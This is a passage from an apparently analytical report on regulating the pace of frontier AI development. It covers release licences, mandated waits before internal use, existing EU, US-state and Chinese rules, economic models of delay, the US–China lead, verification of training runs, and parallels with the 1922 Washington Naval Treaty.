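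Under any of these systems, the risk of failing a review can make rushing less attractive. Suppose a developer could save 10 days by skipping some checks, but its chance of failing the review would rise from 10% to 30%, and a failure means another 60-day review. Skipping the checks would then add an average of 12 days of review, more than the 10 days saved, so the developer does better by being careful. This works only if the agency's tests catch the problems that the skipped checks would have found.

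A system that removed the lead could greatly reduce the risk from racing. In Gan's racing model, ending competition for a prize removes over 90% of the extra risk from racing if full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 69% if it carries a 25% chance. The shares are smaller if each developer is first made to count all the danger it adds. Averaged over both orders of making these two changes, they are 65% and 44%. But a shared release date equalises only the start of sales, so a developer that finishes early can still use its model in-house.

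### Release and internal use

If a licence covers only release, A can use its new model from day 0 to build the next one. Customers get each model 60 days late, but A's research does not slow down.

The research might even speed up, because chips A had set aside for the new model's customers would be free in the meantime. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of the computing power a developer devotes to it. If A raised research's share of its computing power from 50% to 60% during the review, research would go about 10% faster, and A would gain nearly six days of progress during the 60-day wait. The real gain would probably be smaller, since customers would keep using the older models.

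However, lost revenue may force a developer that funds training through sales to postpone its next run, although a company that can raise tens of billions of dollars from investors can probably wait 60 days. Release licences make most sense against dangers from customers, such as people who use a model to attack computer systems, and do little about accidents inside the company, such as the July breach.

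### Proposals that cover development

By November, Amodei wanted the law to regulate how companies train models and use them internally. His second essay on pacing proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially, before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Companies would also have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either activity. Parekh calls the combination something close to "a license to train".

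By the same calculation as for Anthropic's 14-day wait, a 75-day wait would set research back by 25 days if the new model made research 50% faster. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
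|---|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continued throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of wide ranges. The first row also assumes the law starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. If the wait applied only to "significantly" better models, a developer could split one large advance into several small ones. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed its wait.

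Lifland supports the wait but wants a longer one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14-day version more harshly, comparing it to a driver in fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. Amodei said Anthropic's own wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

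Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree more about how to slow development beyond that. In September Amodei suggested either capping the computing power used for capability research or blocking models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He now prefers blocking models because it rewards companies for making them safer, while Lifland prefers the cap.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares a cap on computing power with a ceiling on risk. The cap fixes how fast capabilities advance but leaves the risk uncertain. The ceiling fixes the risk, but how long it delays development depends on how productive safety research is. In his scenario, the delay is 12 months, but it would be 25 months if safety research were half as productive as he assumes and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. Developers would find the cap easier to plan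 for, but the ceiling protects the public better, provided that someone can measure the risk.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

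In Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill's definition includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Models already on sale match people at many tasks, so a court might decide that the ban covers them. A licensing agency could revise a technical threshold as it learned more, but a criminal statute would be much harder to revise.

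Neither plan was close to becoming law in early December. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but President Trump, who rejected the call for a slowdown, can veto what they pass.

### What existing law requires

Of the four main legal systems that regulate the release of frontier models, only China's requires approval first.

| Place | Before or at release | Can officials hold a model back? |
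|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, test them and reduce serious risks | Not by withholding approval, but the Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it |
| California | Publish a safety framework and a report on the new model | No; the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
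| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | No; penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| China | Pass a security assessment and register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion | Yes |

A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the European threshold or learning that a model will pass it. Developers often reach this point during training, so officials may know about a model months before customers do, but they have no fixed period in which to approve it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is large enough to make a company think carefully before refusing a request to withdraw a model.

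California's SB 53 might delay a release indirectly, because it penalises large developers that break their own published frameworks. If a company's framework rules out releasing a model above some level of risk, releasing it anyway would violate the law. But the company can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes and explains the change, and a $1 million penalty is trivial next to the revenue from a leading model. Large developers must also send summaries of the risks from using their models internally to the state, but the act gives the state no power to stop that use.

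New York's legislature originally passed a bill that prohibited releasing a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version the governor negotiated dropped this prohibition. Amodei describes both states' acts and a similar one in Illinois as transparency laws. He wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas.

China's rules can delay a launch for months, but they were written mainly to control the output the public sees. For example, regulators check whether a service refuses to produce politically forbidden content. The rules don't apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so they do little to restrain the race to develop models.

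### The economics of going slower

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. In the model, each sector of an economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may have disastrous uses. If a disaster strikes, some sectors won't be able to switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

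Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but every quiet year makes it less likely. Let μ be the current probability that the technology is dangerous, and λ the rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is. Then μ falls at the rate

λμ(1 − μ).

If μ starts at 20% and λ is 10% a year, ten quiet years bring μ down to about 8%.

The best policy is to adopt the technology first where it could do the least harm, and to spread it slowly until society is fairly sure it's safe. Private firms adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If the government can't set such taxes, it can still help by prohibiting the riskiest uses until the danger looks small enough. A licensing agency could do something similar by approving a model for office work before approving it to run power grids.

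Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the possible damage is large, a faster-improving technology should eventually spread more slowly. This is because its dangers grow with its abilities, and when the future gains are huge, the loss from a short delay is small by comparison. Their finding is close to the opposite of the usual argument that AI is too valuable to delay.

The result depends on the model's assumption that people learn about the technology's dangers at the same rate however many sectors use it. If some dangers appear only in use, people learn less by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both from use and from the passage of time. In its model, a firm may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others, and it can't undo an expansion.

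In a model with a single firm, the regulator gets the best worst-case result by limiting how far the technology can expand in each period and adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. The limit should follow the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself. A firm that goes slower than the limit has a reason to wait, such as the chance of learning bad news, and society benefits from the wait too. In a race, however, a developer with private doubts might still go as fast as the limit allows because its rival would.

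A testing stage can also work better than a tax. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study developers whose beliefs about the risk differ and are hidden from the regulator. No tax leads all of them to the right choice. In their solution, which is much like a licence with conditions, the regulator either allows immediate release or requires a controlled trial, then uses the results to decide between release and withdrawal.

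Slowing down can also raise the risk, because a dangerous model may cause harm every month it exists. In his work on risk ceilings, Gan separates this danger from the danger of each step to a stronger model. A slower developer takes the same steps but spends longer at each level. In his scenario, a limit on research that lengthened the takeoff from 18 months to 30 would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing in the extra time.

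If safety research is as productive as he assumes, an immediate 12-month pause that moves the freed computing power into safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points. The difference comes from what people learn during the pause. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, but the figures suggest that an agency should care at least as much about what developers do during a pause as about how long it lasts.

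### Capture and weak expertise

Anthropic has promised substantial financial backing for its own legislative proposal on testing, which raises suspicions of regulatory capture. The cigarette companies' case suggests judging a law by its terms rather than by whether the industry supports it. Two of the usual warning signs are missing here. Amodei opposes a broad ban on stricter state laws, and he writes that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted by Mowshowitz).

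The choice of testers is more worrying, because if developers can pick among private evaluators, an evaluator may win business by being lenient. The FAA, which Amodei takes as his model, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators blamed both Boeing and weak oversight. An agency could reduce the problem by assigning evaluators itself.

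The agency would also have to compete with developers' salaries to hire people who understand frontier models. The FDA was short of reviewers until 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. Fees would help an AI agency hire, but they could make it dependent on the companies it regulates.

Simpler rules take less expertise to enforce. Inspectors enforcing a waiting period have to know which model the researchers are using. To enforce a cap on research computing, they must also tell capability research from safety research, which is harder. A risk ceiling requires them to estimate the danger itself, and Anthropic's ambiguous biology tests show how hard that can be. A new agency might therefore start with the waiting period, even though it's a cruder tool.

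### Wrong decisions

Even good tests will fail some safe models and pass some dangerous ones. Suppose 10 models in every 1,000 are dangerous, and the tests catch 90% of those but also fail 5% of the safe ones. The agency would block 9 dangerous models and about 50 safe ones, so roughly 85% of the models it blocked would be safe. Blocking every model that failed would still be worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model did more than about five and a half times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

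Officials may not weigh wrongful approvals and wrongful bans equally. The public can see the victims of a product that an agency wrongly approved, while people who would have benefited from one it wrongly blocked may never know. This could make an agency too cautious, although companies and presidents also pressure it to approve products. Short bans with a quick second review would reduce the harm of wrongly blocking a model. Lifland expects disputed decisions under any licensing system but would still give the government the power to block models, because he doesn't trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work in the public's interest.

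### Open-weight models

An agency can stop an open-weight model only before the developer publishes the weights. It would have to consider in advance what people might do after removing the safeguards, so it would probably refuse more of these models or take longer to review them. That would hurt small companies and researchers who rely on free models. An exemption like the White House framework's would avoid that harm but leave these releases unreviewed.

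Publishing research openly might also slow the race. In an idealised version of Gan's racing model, every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. No developer can get ahead, so all of them slow to the pace they would choose together. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, and the model leaves out misuse by people who download the weights. Still, the result suggests that an agency should treat publishing research methods differently from publishing a dangerous model.

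### The cost of waiting

Delay also postpones any good the models would do. A review of releases causes this delay roughly once, but the delays from limits on development can add up from one model to the next.

Suppose AI's benefits would flow at a steady rate for 50 years unless a catastrophe ended them at the start. A 60-day delay would give up 2 of those 600 months of benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than a third of a percentage point. This calculation leaves out everything else a catastrophe would destroy, and including those losses would strengthen the case for delay. It also leaves out people who would die in those two months without a treatment that AI could have helped to find, and later benefits can't compensate them.

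Customers can lose much more at first under longer delays. One of Gan's policies cuts the risk from 75% to 8% even when safety research is about 30% less productive than he assumes. Customers lose only 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but they get no service for the first 30 months. A company or government would struggle to keep such a policy in place that long. If regulators knew that safety research was at least as productive as he assumes, they could meet the same risk ceiling with customers losing as little as about 4% of the value over five years. Customers would still lose around half of the value in the first two years.

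## Rival states: the United States and China

An American licensing law would bind every developer in the United States but none in China. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, they would eventually catch up, and Washington would have to lift the limit or let them take the lead. The third step of Amodei's plan, coordination with authoritarian governments, addresses this problem.

### How much delay a lead can buy

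Suppose American developers are L months ahead, and a law cuts their speed to a fraction f of normal while Chinese developers continue as before. The Chinese developers catch up after

L/(1 − f) months.

A law that slows American developers can delay them in total by no more than their lead over China. With a seven-month lead, a law that halved American speed could last 14 months before China caught up, and one that cut it by a tenth could last 70. In both cases the Americans would end up seven months behind where they would otherwise have been.

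A government would probably want to stop well short of that point, because it can't measure the lead to within a month or two and its developers would need time to get back to full speed.

### The size of the gap

Epoch AI has the most useful estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones, because it measures the gap in time. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

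A newer Epoch AI comparison covers open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese. Since January 2026 they have trailed closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the same index. But the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain would take about seven months. Either progress sped up in 2026 or the two methods measure the lag in months differently.

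scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that the measured time gap between the two countries depends on the method. Developers release models in jumps, so there is rarely an American model with exactly the same score as the Chinese one. Comparing the Chinese model with the next higher-scoring American model understates the gap, and comparing it with the next lower-scoring one overstates it. Fitting a smooth line to each country's scores avoids having to choose between them.

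Other figures make the gap look very small. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3% in October. A percentage difference in scores is hard to convert into months, and it varies with the test. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about 21% below the leading model on the Artificial Analysis index that month.

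The gap may soon widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. Four to nine months therefore seems a reasonable range for late 2026. All these figures compare models that outsiders can test, so they exclude any that developers in either country are keeping private.

### Chips, copying and open weights

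Export controls on chips could make a slowdown last longer by slowing China too. If American developers slow to a fraction f of their normal speed and Chinese developers move at a fraction r of that normal speed, the United States can accept a total delay of L(1 − f)/(r − f) before China catches up, where L is the American lead. With a seven-month lead and r at 0.8, halving American speed would allow nearly 12 months of delay instead of seven. A law that cut American speed by a fifth or less could last indefinitely, because China would never catch up. But an r of 0.8 is optimistic, since it should have made the gap grow steadily, and estimates of the gap don't show that.

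The most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was the H200, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called second-tier, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the controls, adding restrictions that also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, which he guessed were "many years behind". If he is wrong about how far behind they are, the controls will lose much of their effect.

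Chinese developers can also learn from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. If a share g of their progress depends on American progress, a US slowdown also slows them, and the US can delay for up to L/(1 − g), rather than L, before losing a lead of L. If g is one third, a seven-month lead would allow a delay of ten and a half months. Delaying a model's release also makes distillation harder, so it can protect the lead, whereas delaying development would use it up.

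A restriction on American releases protects the public only until a comparable open-weight model appears. For a limit on development, the relevant gap is with the best Chinese model, open or closed. Alibaba, for example, has kept the stronger version of its latest flagship model closed.

China also has many more developers near the frontier than the United States. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American leaders and a rotating group of dozens in China. An agreement Beijing signed would have to bind all of them.

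### The talks of September and November 2026

President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards both governments published lists of what they had agreed, with almost the same wording on AI. The two countries would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The Chinese list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), gives November as the date of the next exchange, while the White House list, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), gives "by November". The White House list also uses "super intelligence" throughout. The White House said both sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese list still uses "AI".

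The channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's agents broke into Chinese systems and Washington wanted to explain that it hadn't ordered an attack. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account presents this as Xi's view rather than an agreement between the two leaders.

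American officials described more than that account contains. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement Bessent described would go further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put that one in writing.

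No official text or reported remark from either meeting limits how fast the two countries develop AI. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), so his guardrails are unlikely to limit the pace of development. He and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

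### What inspectors could check

An agreement on pace would need a way to catch cheating, and large training runs are the easiest thing to find. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A run of 10^26 operations, which is small for a leading model now, would take 100 days on about 29,000 of these chips. They would draw around 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes use. A thousand chips would fit in an ordinary building, but in 100 days they could perform about a third of 10^25 operations, the threshold at which developers must notify the European Commission.

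| What to check | How | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | Work split among many small sites |
| Advanced chips | Factory and sales records, counts on site | Smuggled chips, undeclared factories |
| Declared training runs | Saved copies of the model, partly retrained by inspectors | Runs that nobody declared |
| Internal use of finished models | Embedded evaluators, usage records | Use on computers the evaluators can't see |
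| Research on better algorithms | Interviews, whistleblowers | Most of it |

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check declared training runs. The developer saves copies of the model during training, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen segments of the run to see whether they get the same result. If the developer had falsified 5% of the segments, 45 random checks would have a 90% chance of catching at least one.

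In a 2025 paper on verifying AI agreements, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them and whistleblower programmes. They cautioned that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies involved. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more confident, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

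Smaller computing sites will matter more as algorithms improve. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which fit in two servers. The draft would also restrict research on algorithms, which would be the hardest part for inspectors to check.

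Inspectors would also see things each government wants to hide. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace, but it's hard to imagine Beijing giving Americans employee-like access to DeepSeek, or Washington letting Chinese officials into OpenAI. Inspectors from a third country, or monitoring devices that report only whether a site is within its limit, would be easier to accept.

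### The Washington Naval Treaty

Rival states have limited a costly arms race before. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could barely afford. Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy. When the naval powers met in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened by offering to scrap 30 large American warships, some still under construction.

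The treaty they signed in February 1922 limited each country's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers.

| Country | Limit, in tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The treaty also stopped the building of new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. Japan had wanted a higher ratio but accepted 3, partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to fortify new bases in much of the western Pacific. American codebreakers had also read Tokyo's cables telling its negotiators how far they could give way.

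The treaty had no inspectors and little need for them, because a battleship took years to build in a large shipyard and rivals could respond long before it went to sea. Smaller breaches were harder to see, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers secretly exceeded their weight limit by a tenth or more.

The rivalry moved to those cruisers. The treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit how many each country could build, so the navies competed to build ships of exactly that size. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on totals. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan set limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and extended the pause on battleships to the end of 1936.

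By then many Japanese officers saw the ratio as an insult and a danger. Japan announced in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty expired two years later. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, far above the old limit of 35,000.

Fifteen years is a long time in AI, and even a three-year treaty on computing power could be worth having. But a secret training run might produce a stronger model within months, leaving rivals much less time to respond than they had while a battleship was being built. Governments could also end the battleship race by cancelling orders, because they were the only customers, whereas AI developers would still have private customers and investors.

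A ratio for computing power would raise Japan's objection again, because it would fix the American lead in place. China would probably want something in return, such as looser export controls. Those would give it more chips, which would help it race if the agreement collapsed.

### Governments that restrain and governments that race

Only a government can make every developer in a country slow down, and only governments can sign a treaty. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June showed how quickly a government can act, but Rasser (2026) argues that Washington needs options between inaction and a shutdown.

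But a government may want to win even more than its companies do. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Officials who think this way might press a cautious developer to go faster, or pay another company to take its place.

Gan's racing formula gives a rough idea of how these two effects combine. With three companies racing, each will wait another month only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. If two governments each took full control of their own developers, the number of racers would fall from three to two and the threshold would drop to 4.25 points, so both would race less. But Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins". If both governments believed that, the prize's share of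 the total value would rise from a half to one, and the threshold would rise back to 8 points.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested in 2025 that fear of sabotage might restrain governments without a treaty. If one country seemed close to a decisive lead, its rivals could hack or physically attack its data centres, and knowing this might deter it from pursuing that lead. The threat depends on rivals noticing the project in time, and detecting such projects is also the main difficulty in verifying an agreement. Rivals might also attack by mistake, and an attack on a data centre could start a war.

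China's own interests may favour some restraint. Thorbecke argues that a government so concerned with control has little reason to tolerate AI systems that escape it. A Chinese policy framework released in September added loss of control to its list of risks, and officials have announced plans for a law covering AI's full life cycle.

Chinese companies have also become more careful. Tencent published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model that included tests by outsiders, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said that recursive self-improvement would require international cooperation. None of these companies has offered to slow down, but these steps weaken the argument that American restraint would be pointless because Chinese developers will race regardless.
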